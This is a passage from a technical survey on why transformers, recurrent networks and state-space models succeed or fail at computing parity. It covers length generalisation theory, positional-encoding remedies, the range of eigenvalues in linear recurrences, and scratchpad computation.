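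The two benchmarks also disagree about EVEN PAIRS. Mean accuracy was 67.7% in one and 99% in the other, although both trained five-layer transformers on strings of up to 40 symbols. They differed in the mask, the encodings, the way of sampling strings and much else. Since design alone changed accuracy by about 30 points, a single score is weak evidence. This sensitivity to design also makes the agreement on parity more convincing, because transformers came nowhere near solving it in either benchmark.

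Thresholds can also hide partial success. Altabaa and colleagues rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0% and perfection as 100%, and they call a task solved above 90%. For parity this means above 95% ordinary accuracy, so a network that was right on 94% of strings would count as a failure. But their grading is generous about random starts, because only one of the networks has to succeed.

They also tested five pretrained language models on strings of up to 128 bits. Each prompt described the task and gave three solved examples, and the models' step-by-step reasoning was switched off. No model solved parity at 128 bits, but none solved MAJORITY or the task of looking up a bit by its position number either, although small transformers trained from scratch learned both of those tasks. The language models' failure on parity in a single pass is therefore weak evidence that parity in particular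 is hard for them.

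## Why a rule learned on short strings fails on long ones

A network that correctly classifies every string of up to 20 bits may have learned to switch its answer at each 1, or it may have learned 21 separate answers, one for each number of 1s from zero to twenty. Both solutions fit the training data, and they differ only on strings with more than twenty 1s. This problem is separate from sharp minima, because it would remain even if training fitted the short strings perfectly.

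### A table with 21 entries

A transformer can build such a table in two steps. Attention averages the bits, and the network combines the average with the string's length to get the number of 1s, k. The feedforward layer then classifies k as odd or even. Its max(0, x) units can do this by computing a zigzag function that is 0 at every even k and 1 at every odd k, and the network answers "odd" when the value is above ½.

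Suppose the training strings are random and have 1 to 20 bits, and the test string has 60 bits, 35 of them 1s. Fitting the training strings requires the zigzag to bend at every count from 1 to 19, but not after that. The last stretch, which falls from 1 at k = 19 to 0 at k = 20, therefore continues in a straight line and reaches −15 at k = 35. The network answers "even" with great confidence, although 35 is odd. It gives the same answer for every count above twenty, so it is right on about half of the strings with more than twenty 1s.

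The last entries in the table also get little training, even though they fall within the training lengths. If the 20 lengths are equally common, only about one string in 2,200 has sixteen or more 1s, and about one in 21 million has twenty.

The 60-bit string is also unfamiliar because the network has never used positions 21 to 60. Chiang and Cholak's construction needs no table, since it looks up the parity of k at position k. But a network that learned this method on short strings, with a separate learned vector for each position, would have no trained vector at position 35.

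Short strings contain enough information to identify the rule. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) proves that a learner can recover any automaton with c states from all binary strings of length up to 2c − 2, if it always chooses the smallest automaton that fits. Parity has two states, so the seven strings of at most two bits are enough. Transformers evidently are not biased toward small automata, and most of the theory in this area is about what they are biased toward instead.

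### Shortcuts in trained networks

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than the string's length, so that it does not follow the automaton one step at a time. They prove that transformers have shortcuts for every finite automaton. For parity, the shortcut is a single layer with a table of counts. The feedforward layer that holds the table must widen as the strings get longer, unless its units compute a periodic function such as the sine.

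They then trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. The networks had to output the automaton's state after every symbol, which for parity means every running parity. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings, though training was unstable. Having a label at every position may help explain why these transformers learned parity on 100-bit strings when others failed on eight bits.

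The parity networks became less accurate when the test strings differed from the training strings. In one test, Liu and colleagues kept the length at 100 but made 1s more or less common than in training, and accuracy fell as the share of 1s moved away from one half. Accuracy was poor on strings whose number of 1s was rare in training. For example, the chance that a million random 100-bit strings include even one with 80 or more 1s is below one in a thousand. In another test, accuracy dropped sharply on strings longer than 100 bits. An LSTM had perfect accuracy in both tests.

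The test at a fixed length is better evidence that the network learned a table of counts, because it had seen every position in training, though the evidence is still indirect. Liu and colleagues found attention heads that sum with equal weights in some trained networks, but they do not claim that their networks implement the theoretical constructions.

*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* tests unfamiliar lengths separately from unfamiliar counts. In one task, the model had to output, at each position, how many times that position's symbol had occurred so far. The training strings had up to 50 symbols and the test strings 51 to 100, but no symbol occurred more than ten times in either. Four-layer transformers with sinusoidal, learned or no positional encodings scored 100% on the longer strings. In another task, the test strings required counts beyond the training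 range. Only four-layer networks with rotary encodings did well, at 98.9%, and they failed when the test strings were four times as long as the training strings.

### Programs that work at every length

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* that transformers tend to learn short programs in RASP-L, their restricted version of RASP, a programming language modelled on transformers. A RASP-L program has no loops, and its variables are signed 8-bit integers, so none can exceed 127. It can compare position numbers and increase or decrease them by 1, but cannot do other arithmetic with them.

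*What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn? A Study in Length Generalization* conjectures that a causal transformer is likely to generalise to longer strings if a single transformer can compute the function at every length, the solution is a simple RASP-L program, and the training data is varied enough that no shorter program fits it.

An experiment with AND shows how this preference can help. Zhou and colleagues trained a transformer to report whether all 20 bits of a string were 1. In training, the last five bits were always 1. In the test strings, the only 0 was among those five, and the transformer still got every answer right. A program that searches the whole string for a 0 takes one line, and a program that ignores the last five bits is longer.

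The preference for short programs does not help with parity. Following the automaton takes a loop, and adding up the bits requires the parity of an arbitrarily large sum, which 8-bit variables cannot hold. Zhou and colleagues found no short program for parity, and their trained networks did no better than guessing on strings five or more symbols longer than those in training. There is a short program for finding the most frequent symbol, and on that task networks trained on strings of at most ten symbols reached a median accuracy of 50% on strings of 60, with 52 possible answers.

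This is a conjecture about behaviour. Its weak point is the word "short", because failing to find a short program does not prove that none exists, and finding the shortest program that fits a training set is probably infeasible.

### C-RASP and the idealised learner

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, replaced RASP-L with a language precise enough for proofs. In C-RASP, short for Counting RASP, each line of a program computes either a truth value or a number at every position. A line can do the following:

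- test which symbol is at the position, or combine earlier truth values with "and" and "not"
- count the positions so far at which an earlier line was true
- add, subtract or compare two counts, or choose between them.

A program for MAJORITY takes three lines, which count the 1s, count the 0s and compare the two counts. A larger version of the language also has periodic functions, such as one that tests whether a position is even, and local functions, which look only at positions within a fixed distance.

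Huang and colleagues prove that parity lies outside even the larger version. One way to see this is to run a program whose periodic functions all repeat every Δ positions on m copies of the block made of a 1 followed by Δ − 1 zeros. For Δ = 2 the strings are 10, 1010, 101010 and so on. Every 1 falls at the same point in the period, so the periodic functions don't help determine whether m is odd. Each extra block adds a fixed amount, possibly zero, to every count of symbols. The result of comparing two such counts can vary at first, but it stays the same from some m onwards. Later lines that count or compare these results settle in the same way. The program therefore gives one answer for all large m, while the parity of the string alternates as m increases.

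C-RASP matters because Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner generalises to longer strings on every function in it. The learner differs from ordinary training in several ways:

1. For a network with context length n, it knows the correct output for every string of length up to n/2. There is no sampling and there are no wrong labels.
2. It finds a network that fits all these outputs exactly. Among such networks, it picks one whose complexity is within 1/n of the lowest possible. Complexity is a sum that includes the numbers of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights, and the attention scores that come from position alone.
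3. The network is a causal transformer with learned position vectors or none. Position may affect the computation only through distances, so that the network works in the same way wherever the string starts in the context.
4. The network has no layer norm and may have any width. It multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the length and rounds them to a fixed number of binary places.

The theorem states that, for every n above some threshold, the chosen network is correct on all strings up to length n, which is twice the training length. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible algorithms. Each wrong one makes a mistake at some length, and the learner discards it once the training strings reach that length.

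This means there is no guarantee for parity, but it does not prove failure. The theorem covers a somewhat more general class of idealised transformers, and Huang and colleagues did not prove that C-RASP describes all of it. They can prove that some functions lie outside that class, because for any function in it, the second half of a string can need only a limited amount of information about the first. This excludes copying and addition, but not parity, which needs only one bit.

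Huang and colleagues wrote C-RASP programs for 13 of the 17 regular languages that Bhattamishra and colleagues had assembled in 2020, and proved that the other four have none. Transformers trained on strings of up to 50 symbols generalised to lengths of 101 to 150 when the language had a program and failed when it didn't. The language of even-length strings has a program only if periodic functions are available.

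In *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026) found an algorithm that decides whether a regular language is in C-RASP without positional functions. They tested whether this predicts length generalization by training transformers on 125 languages with strings up to length 50 and testing them up to length 500. Accuracy stayed near 100% on the languages in C-RASP and usually collapsed soon after length 50 on the others. For each language, they tried up to 1,000 random starts and chose the settings that did best on the longest strings, which favoured success.

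Every regular language in C-RASP is star-free, which rules out every form of modular counting. C-RASP also excludes some star-free languages, so modular counting is only one of the reasons a language can fall outside it. One example is the set of strings of a's, b's and e's in which the last symbol other than e is a b. A two-state automaton can recognise this language, and so can hard attention, by reading the most recent a or b, but transformers still fail on it at longer lengths.

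### How long the training strings must be

Huang and colleagues' theorem does not give the training length at which generalisation begins, and later work has tried to calculate it. For one-layer C-RASP programs, Chen, Ma and Li prove that the training strings need a length of order T², where T limits the size of the program's constants. They give a larger bound for a restricted kind of two-layer program.

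*Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) uses a simulation argument. If every long string has a short counterpart that produces nearly the same values inside the network, two networks that agree on short strings must also nearly agree on long ones. For one layer with p binary places of precision, the bound on the length of the short strings is the larger of two terms. The first grows polynomially with the size of the weights and the alphabet, and the second is 2^(p/γ), where γ is the smallest gap between different attention scores. With p = 8, the second term is 256 for γ = 1 and 65,536 for γ = ½.

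The short string in the simulation has to contain the same fraction of each symbol as the long one. But strings of different lengths can have the same fraction of 1s and opposite parities, so the correct answer for the short string may differ from the correct answer for the long one.

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for C-RASP programs in general, no algorithm can compute a sufficient training length from the size of the program, even at depth two. The proof translates polynomial equations into C-RASP programs, so that a program accepts some string exactly when its equation has a whole-number solution. To distinguish such a program from one that rejects everything, a learner must see a string that the program accepts. A computable limit on the length of that string would make it possible to decide whether any given polynomial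 equation has a whole-number solution, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method can do this.

A computable bound on the required length exists if the transformer uses a fixed number of bits everywhere, including inside attention. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues show that this length is exponential in the size of the program in the worst case. Without positional encodings, such transformers correspond to automata that can never return to a state they have left, so they cannot compute parity, whose automaton returns to "even" at every second 1.

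In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) also account for the number of training strings. Two such transformers that agree on all strings up to length C agree everywhere, because C is at least the longest chain of states that the automaton comparing them can pass through. The learner draws random parameter settings until one fits the sample. Its error on longer strings is at most a constant divided by N × a, where N is the number of training strings and a is the probability that K fair coin tosses give at least C heads. K is the maximum training length, and the alphabet has two symbols. If C is 20, a is about one in a million for K = 20 and 0.56 for K = 40, so doubling the maximum training length reduces the number of strings needed for the same error bound by a factor of about 590,000.

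These results qualify the common complaint that transformers do not generalise to longer strings. If the target function is in the right class, the training strings may have been too short. The bounds do not extend to parity, because they all assume that the target is in the class and parity is not.

### Remedies on the input side

Many attempts to improve length generalisation address positions that the network did not see in training. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives each training batch a random set of position numbers between 1 and 2,048, in increasing order. A string of five bits might have the positions 12, 340, 977, 1,205 and 1,980. The network therefore trains on large position numbers even when the strings are short, but the method requires knowing the maximum test length in advance.

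They trained on lengths up to 40 and tested on lengths from 41 to 500, reporting the best of 30 runs for each encoding. Accuracy rose by an average of 12 points across 15 tasks. With relative encodings, string reversal rose from 58.3% to 95.1%. With rotary encodings, cycle navigation, which counts modulo 5, rose from 23.6% to 73.6%. The best parity score rose only from 51.9% to 52.6%, still close to chance. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo, 2026) draws positions from a continuous range instead, but this also addresses unfamiliar positions, not unfamiliar counts.

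A simpler method shifts all positions in a training string by the same random amount. In the counting experiments above, this worked much better than randomised positions. On parity, Liu and colleagues found that shifting improved accuracy on longer strings, but not to 100%, and that removing positional encodings had a similar effect. Zhou and colleagues also shifted positions in training, but their parity networks still scored at chance. Liu and colleagues' networks received a label after every bit, which may explain the difference.

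If a network fails on long strings because its training did not include large enough counts, training can supply them more directly. *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* describes transformers trained on strings with up to 50 copies of one symbol and up to 100 of a helper symbol. Two-layer networks with rotary or no positional encodings then counted the first symbol perfectly from 51 to 100. This only raises the limit, since every count tested had still appeared in training. The task closest to parity in those experiments was to give each symbol's count so far modulo 4. After training on strings of up to 64 symbols, four-layer networks were tested on strings of 65 to 128. They scored 98.2% with sinusoidal encodings and 39.8% with rotary ones, but the counts per symbol covered the same range in training and testing.

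Zhou and colleagues added index hints to the input by putting a label before each bit, so that 00110 becomes a0 b0 c1 d1 e0. The network can then find a bit by its label instead of its position. For parity, they combined the hints with a scratchpad in which the network wrote the label of each 1 and the running parity. The table compares the results on parity.

| Change to the input | Trained on | Tested on | Result on parity |
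|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised positions (Ruoss and colleagues) | up to 40 bits | 41–500 bits | 52.6%, against 51.9% without |
| Shifted positions (Liu and colleagues) | 100 bits | longer strings | better, but not perfect |
| Shifted positions (Zhou and colleagues) | several maximum lengths | 5 or more extra symbols | no better than guessing |
| Index hints and a scratchpad (Zhou and colleagues) | up to 30 bits | 50 bits | some runs perfect |
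| Index hints and a scratchpad (Zhou and colleagues) | up to 40 bits | 50 bits | all runs perfect |

The network solved the longer strings only with both the hints and a scratchpad, and the hints alone probably would not have been enough. For addition, the hints alone were enough when the network wrote the sum from the last digit to the first, because it could use the digit it had just written to help work out each carry. When it wrote the sum in the usual order, the hints alone failed on chains of carries longer than those in training. In parity without a scratchpad, the network writes nothing before its answer, so it has no running parity to look up.

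## Recurrent networks and state-space models

A recurrent network can store the running parity in its state, so it needs neither a scratchpad nor a table of counts. Two hidden units are enough. They work like the 1986 network for two bits, but the network reuses them at every step, and the two bits are the parity so far and the next input bit.

### A parity network with two units

Let p be the parity so far, with 0 for even and 1 for odd. The network adds the next bit x to p. Unit a switches on if the sum is above 0.5, unit b switches on if it is above 1.5, and the new parity is a − b. Written as a recurrence:

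a(t) = step(a(t−1) − b(t−1) + x(t) − 0.5)

b(t) = step(a(t−1) − b(t−1) + x(t) − 1.5)

Here step is 1 for positive numbers and 0 otherwise, and both units start at 0. The table follows 10110 through the network.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit x | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Previous parity + x | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| New parity a − b | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

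If the first bit is 0 instead, every parity flips, giving 0, 0, 1, 0, 0. A 0 leaves both states as they are and a 1 swaps them, so no symbol makes two different states equal. Flipping the first bit therefore still reverses the answer after a million more symbols, whereas in an attention average over n symbols its effect shrinks like 1/n.

The weights also need little precision. For strings of any length, the first threshold can lie anywhere between 0 and 1 and the second anywhere between 1 and 2, because the units return to exactly 0 or 1 after each step, so errors do not build up. In Chiang and Cholak's transformer, the tolerance for errors shrinks as the strings grow.

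### Why a reliable memory is hard to learn

Gradient descent cannot train step functions, because their slope is 0 almost everywhere. If we replace step(z) with 1/(1 + e^(−10z)), the network works almost as before, and p stays within 0.02 of 0 or 1. A small error in p shrinks to less than a tenth of its size at every step.

This makes the memory reliable, but it also removes the training signal. Backpropagation computes how the loss depends on an early state by multiplying the same factors, one for each step in between. Over 20 steps, the product is below 10⁻²⁰, so the gradient with respect to the early state is almost zero, even though flipping a bit 20 steps back reverses the answer.

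Hochreiter described this vanishing-gradient problem in 1991, and in 1994 Bengio, Simard and Frasconi presented it as a trade-off between storing information for a long time and learning efficiently by gradient descent. Factors larger than 1 instead make the gradient grow exponentially. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the LSTM to avoid both problems. Its memory cell adds new content to the old instead of recomputing everything, so a gradient can pass through many steps at nearly constant size.

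### Guessing the weights at random

Bengio and co-authors used parity as a test of long memory, and most of the training methods they tried failed on it. Schmidhuber and Hochreiter (1996), in *Guessing Can Outperform Many Long Time Lag Algorithms*, then showed that a much cruder method could solve many such tests faster. The method redraws all the weights at random until the network classifies every training string correctly.

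In *Evaluating Benchmark Problems by Random Guessing*, Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio (1999) drew each weight from the range −100 to 100 and used 100 training strings of 500 to 600 symbols. The first three rows of the table are earlier results that they quote, and the others are their own averages over at least ten searches.

| Method | String length | Trials | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing | 25–50 | about 810,000 | none |
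| Discrete error backpropagation | 25–50 | about 54,000 | 5% |
| Input/output hidden Markov model | 250–500 | about 3,400 | 12% |
| Guessing, 1 hidden unit | 500–600 | 2,906 | at most 1% |
| Guessing, 10 hidden units | 500–600 | 2,797 | at most 1% |
| Guessing, 10 hidden units without connections to themselves | 500–600 | 250 | at most 1% |
| Guessing, 1 hidden unit, noisy inputs | 500–600 | 41,400 | at most 1% |

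In the best case, about one in 250 random networks computed the parity of strings of more than 500 bits. With weights this large, most units are almost always fully on or fully off, as in the two-unit network, so the exact values matter little. Schmidhuber and colleagues note that guessing typically finds flat minima, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the error. For transformers, Hahn and Rofin proved that the minima for parity become sharp as the strings grow.

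The result shows that solutions are common enough in small networks to find by guessing, so the failures of gradient training in the 1990s did not come from a lack of solutions. Guessing becomes impractical when a task needs many weights or precise ones. The result also cast doubt on parity as a test of long memory, so in *LSTM Can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems*, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM on a problem that guessing cannot solve quickly.

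### How well trained recurrent networks do

With modern training, these networks usually solve parity. The best ones scored 100% in the benchmarks of 2020, 2022 and 2024, and the last two benchmarks used strings of up to 500 bits.

A model's best score can be high even when most of its runs fail. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) reports the best and median of three runs for the sLSTM, a newer version of the LSTM. Grazzi and colleagues trained it on strings of 3 to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 40 to 256, with scores scaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On parity, the best and median runs both scored 1.000. On arithmetic modulo 5 without brackets, the best run scored 0.787 but the median only 0.124, so at least two of the three runs mostly failed. The sLSTM's developers had reported a perfect score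 on that task, which Grazzi and colleagues could not reproduce.

However, such networks are slow to train on the billions of tokens used for language models. Each state depends nonlinearly on the one before, so a computer has to process the string one symbol at a time.

### Linear updates

Linear recurrent networks avoid this by restricting the update to

h(t) = A(x(t)) · h(t−1) + B(x(t)).

The factor A and the added term B may depend on the symbol in complicated ways, but the old state only gets multiplied and added to. Two such steps in a row make another step of the same form, because

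h(2) = A₂A₁ · h(0) + (A₂B₁ + B₂).

A computer can therefore merge neighbouring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. For 1,024 symbols, this takes ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. Most state-space models, including Mamba, work this way, as do gated linear attention (GLA) and DeltaNet. They stack several of these layers, with nonlinear networks between them that act on each position separately.

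In Mamba and GLA, each number in the state is multiplied by its own factor, which an exponential or a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. This range prevents the state from growing too large on long strings, but it also makes parity hard.

### One number and its factor

If the state is a single number and the string contains only 1s, the factor a and the added term b are the same at every step. Suppose b is 1 and the state starts at 0.

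| Factor a | State after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ones | What happens later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | stays at 1 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, 1.9375 | approaches 2 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | grows without limit |
| −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | alternates forever |

With a factor a between 0 and 1, the state never reverses direction. It settles to a fixed value or, if a is exactly 1, keeps moving steadily. For a = 0.5, a state stored as a 32-bit number stops changing after about 25 steps, and from then on the network cannot distinguish an odd number of 1s from an even number.

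A factor of 1 gives an exact count of the 1s, which determines the parity. But the next part of the network would have to change its answer every time the count goes up by one, as a transformer with a table of counts must, and normalisation makes this harder. If the network rescales the pair (k, 1), where k is the count, to length 1, the result approaches (1, 0) as k grows, and neighbouring counts become indistinguishable.

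With a factor of −1, the state alternates. For general strings, the network multiplies the state by a and adds b at each step, using a = −1 and b = 1 for each 1, and a = 1 and b = 0 for each 0. On 10110, starting from 0, the state goes through 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, which are the running parities.

### Why more layers do not help

*The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (Sarrof, Veitsman and Hahn, 2024) proves that no state-space model with nonnegative factors recognises PARITY at every length. The theorem holds for any number of layers and any smooth functions A and B. It assumes that each number in the state has its own factor, and that the network stores numbers of any size but with a fixed number of fractional bits.

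The proof uses strings of only 1s. In the first layer, every number in the state either converges or diverges to infinity. Normalisation turns the diverging numbers into ratios, which also converge. With a fixed number of binary places, a converging sequence eventually stops changing, so from some point on the second layer receives the same input at every step. The same argument applies to each later layer. On long enough strings, the network gives the same answer for n and n + 1 ones.

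A negative factor is not enough if it is the same for every symbol, as in the older time-invariant models. Suppose all factors are 1 or −1 and the input is 10 repeated m times. Each 10 block multiplies the state by 1 in either case, so the sign changes cancel, but the parity of the string still depends on m. Sarrof and colleagues extend this argument to complex factors whose angles are rational numbers of degrees. The factor therefore has to depend on the symbol and be able to take negative or complex values. Every model in their 2024 survey lacked one of these properties.

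They also prove that models with nonnegative factors recognise exactly the star-free regular languages. Masked hard attention without positional encodings has the same limit, although it works differently.

To test this, Sarrof and colleagues trained Mamba on the 27 languages from the 2020 benchmark, with the same whole-string scoring. LSTMs were perfect on all 27. Mamba was nearly perfect on the star-free languages, including on strings longer than those in training. On parity, its score rose with the number of layers.

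| Mamba on parity | 1–50 bits (training lengths) | 51–100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 27.0% | 0% |
| 2 layers | 80.1% | 4.2% |
| 3 layers | 91.2% | 16.7% |

Adding layers, up to twelve in total, helped Mamba little or not at all on languages like this one where it struggled. The three-layer score is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem does not cover strings of up to 50 bits. On strings that short, Mamba could count the 1s and learn the parity of each possible count.

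At the training lengths, Mamba scored at most 4.2% on recognising even-length strings of a single symbol, while the transformer scored 100%. A transformer can get the answer from its positional encoding, which Mamba does not have.

### Allowing factors from −1 to 1

Sarrof and colleagues showed that a model with negative factors could solve parity in theory, but they did not train one. Grazzi and colleagues trained such a model and extended the theorem to models such as DeltaNet, in which a matrix mixes the numbers in the state.

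For a matrix, the eigenvalues take the place of the single factor. They are the numbers by which the matrix multiplies certain vectors. By Theorem 1, a linear recurrent network with finite precision and finitely many layers can solve parity at every length only if at least one layer has, for some input, a matrix with a negative or complex eigenvalue. The proof assumes that the network multiplies the matrices exactly and rounds only the products.

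DeltaNet's matrix multiplies the part of the state along one chosen direction by 1 − β, where β is between 0 and 1, and leaves the rest unchanged. All its eigenvalues are therefore between 0 and 1. Grazzi and colleagues changed 1 − β to 1 − 2β, and in Mamba they replaced each factor s with 2s − 1. Both changes allow values from −1 to 1 without extra computation. No factor exceeds 1 in absolute value, so repeated multiplication still cannot make the state grow without bound.

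They tested the change with the same training and test lengths as for the sLSTM. Scores again run from 0 (guessing) to 1 (perfect), and each cell gives the best of three runs, then the median.

| Model | Parity | Arithmetic modulo 5, no brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.022, 0.003 | 0.031, 0.018 |
| sLSTM | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.787, 0.124 |
| Mamba, factors 0 to 1 | 0.000, 0.000 | 0.095, 0.066 |
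| Mamba, factors −1 to 1 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.241, 0.214 |
| DeltaNet, factors 0 to 1 | 0.017, 0.010 | 0.314, 0.214 |
| DeltaNet, factors −1 to 1 | 1.000, 0.999 | 0.971, 0.826 |

The change took both models from chance to perfect accuracy on parity. These are median results, so they did not depend on a lucky run. Since nothing else about the models changed, this is unusually direct evidence that the range of the factors caused the failure. Training also found the solution easily, perhaps partly because 2s − 1 is almost exactly −1 whenever s is close to 0, so the weights do not need precise values.

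A factor slightly off −1 can also keep the sign of the state correct. If the state starts at 1 and nothing is added to it, multiplying by −0.99 at each 1 shrinks it to about 0.007 after 500 ones, but the sign is still right. Unlike the two-unit network, however, a linear update cannot restore the state to full size.

The positive range is useful in Mamba2, GLA and the mLSTM, a linear relative of the sLSTM, because these models multiply long chains of factors by adding their logarithms, which requires positive numbers. In early tests, extending the range to negative values made GLA perform worse. Grazzi and colleagues suggest adding the logarithms of the absolute values and tracking the signs separately. Multiplying the signs is a parity computation, since the product is negative exactly when an odd number of the factors are negative.

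The benefits for language modelling are small so far. Grazzi and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, and training was as stable as before. The wider range improved DeltaNet's predictions of code and mathematical text but worsened Mamba's. At 1.3 billion parameters, DeltaNet's average accuracy on six standard language tests was 52.4% with the wider range and 53.1% without it.

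### Counting modulo 3 takes a rotation

A sign has only two values, so one layer of sign flips cannot count modulo 3. Two layers can count modulo 4. On a string of 1s, the first layer alternates between 1 and 0, and the second flips its sign only when the first outputs 1. The second layer's signs are then −, −, +, +, repeating every four steps. Each further layer can at most double the period, so L layers can reach periods of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 2ᴸ, but never 3.

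Grazzi and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a finite-precision linear network needs complex eigenvalues to count modulo any m that is not a power of two. These eigenvalues can belong to one of its matrices or to a product of several matrices that a higher layer applies in sequence. Real diagonal and real triangular matrices never produce them, even with negative entries.

A matrix with complex eigenvalues can rotate the state. To count 1s modulo 3, a network can store the state as an arrow in the plane and turn it by 120° at each 1, so three 1s return it to its original direction. Counting modulo m uses an angle of 360°/m. For parity, m = 2 and the angle is 180°, which reverses the arrow and so multiplies the state by −1.

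The angle has to be accurate. If it is off by 0.01°, after 6,000 ones the arrow is off by 60°, halfway to the next remainder. A real factor near −1 does not have this problem, because its sign cannot drift.

With a factor of −1, DeltaNet's matrix reflects the state in a line, but it cannot rotate the state. A second reflection in the same line undoes the first. Two reflections in different lines rotate the state by twice the angle between the lines, so a model that applies two reflections per symbol can count modulo any m in one layer. Grazzi and colleagues prove that two layers are enough if each applies one reflection per symbol.

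The first layer flips a number at every symbol and so records whether the position is odd or even. The second layer uses this to choose its mirror. For m = 3, a 1 at an odd position reflects the arrow in a line at −30°, and a 1 at an even position in a line at 90°. For a string of 1s this gives:

| Number of 1s | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the arrow | 0° | 300° | 240° | 60° | 120° | 180° | 0° |
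| Remainder modulo 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Each remainder corresponds to two directions of the arrow, one for even positions and one for odd positions. A 0 reflects the arrow across a line at 30°, which swaps each remainder's two directions and leaves the count unchanged.

The results on arithmetic modulo 5 fit this theory. With the wider range, DeltaNet nearly solved the task, while Mamba, whose factors act on each number separately, reached only 0.241. The results on addition modulo 60 fit less well, because Mamba with the wider range did best. However, each model was run only once, and results on longer strings were poor. Grazzi and colleagues suspect that the models had learned shortcuts.

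### From two states to five objects

Parity is also the simplest case of tracking objects that change places. With two objects, each swap reverses their order, and the final order depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd. With five objects the problem is much harder. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) shows that tasks like following chess moves or evaluating code depend on this kind of tracking.

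Models with diagonal matrices, such as Mamba, and models with the same matrix at every step can provably compute only functions in TC0 if they store each number in a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the input length. The main reason is that constant-depth threshold circuits can multiply n numbers together. Tracking the positions of five objects as they are rearranged is as hard as any problem in the larger class NC1, so these models cannot do it if TC0 and NC1 are different, as most theorists believe. *The Computational Limits of State-Space Models and Mamba* reaches the same conclusion for numbers with polynomially many bits.

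This theorem does not rule out parity, because parity is in TC0. Sarrof and colleagues rule it out by fixing the number of binary places and using the sign of the factors. Alsmann, Noori and Lange (2026), in *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics*, likewise find that what these models can compute depends strongly on the gating mechanism and on whether precision is fixed.

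Merrill and colleagues tested their prediction on three problems with 60 states each. One was addition modulo 60, and in the other two the order of the symbols matters. They looked for the smallest number of layers that classified more than 90% of strings correctly. One recurrent layer was enough for all three problems at every length tested. On the two problems where order matters, transformers, Mamba and its predecessor S4 needed more layers as the strings got longer. One of those two problems is in TC0, so the theorem cannot fully explain this.

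A linear model whose full matrix depends on the input symbol solved all three problems with one layer, so a linear update does not itself prevent a network from tracking state.

Updating a large hidden state with a full matrix takes a lot of computation, but applying a reflection takes little. A single reflection can swap two objects, and rearranging k objects takes at most k − 1 swaps. Grazzi and colleagues prove that one layer with k − 1 reflections per symbol can track any reversible automaton in which no symbol moves more than k states. With enough layers and reflections, such networks can recognise every regular language, though the number of layers in their construction can grow exponentially with the number of automaton states.

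In the experiments on five objects, the models were trained on sequences of 32 symbols. When each symbol swapped at most one pair of objects, a one-layer DeltaNet with the wider range learned the task fully, while a five-layer DeltaNet with the original range worked only slightly beyond the training length. When each symbol could be any of the 120 rearrangements, every model's accuracy fell to zero before length 30.

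Later work also allows eigenvalues from −1 to 1. *DeltaProduct* (2025) multiplies several reflections for each symbol instead of using one, so a single layer can rotate the state or rearrange several objects at once. The computation per step grows in proportion to the number of reflections. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) also builds on matrices of this kind and identifies the range from −1 to 1 as the condition for tracking parity and composing rearrangements.

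## Computing parity in steps or with more layers

A recurrent network keeps the parity of the bits read so far in its state. A transformer has no such state, but with a scratchpad or chain of thought it can write down the parity after each bit and read it back. Here is how that works for the string 101110, with 1 for odd parity and 0 for even.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
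| Bit read | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Previous result | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New result | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Each new result is the exclusive or of the two entries above it. The last result is 0, so the string has an even number of 1s.

### Why the steps are easy

When the transformer writes the fifth result, it can see six bits and four earlier results, but only the fifth bit and the fourth result matter. Flipping the second bit at this point doesn't change the fifth result, because the earlier results already include its effect. Each step therefore has a sensitivity of 2 at any string length, while answering in one pass has a sensitivity of n. By Theorem 7 of Hahn and Rofin, the sensitivity of each step also stays below a constant for every finite automaton if the network writes out the automaton's states one by one.

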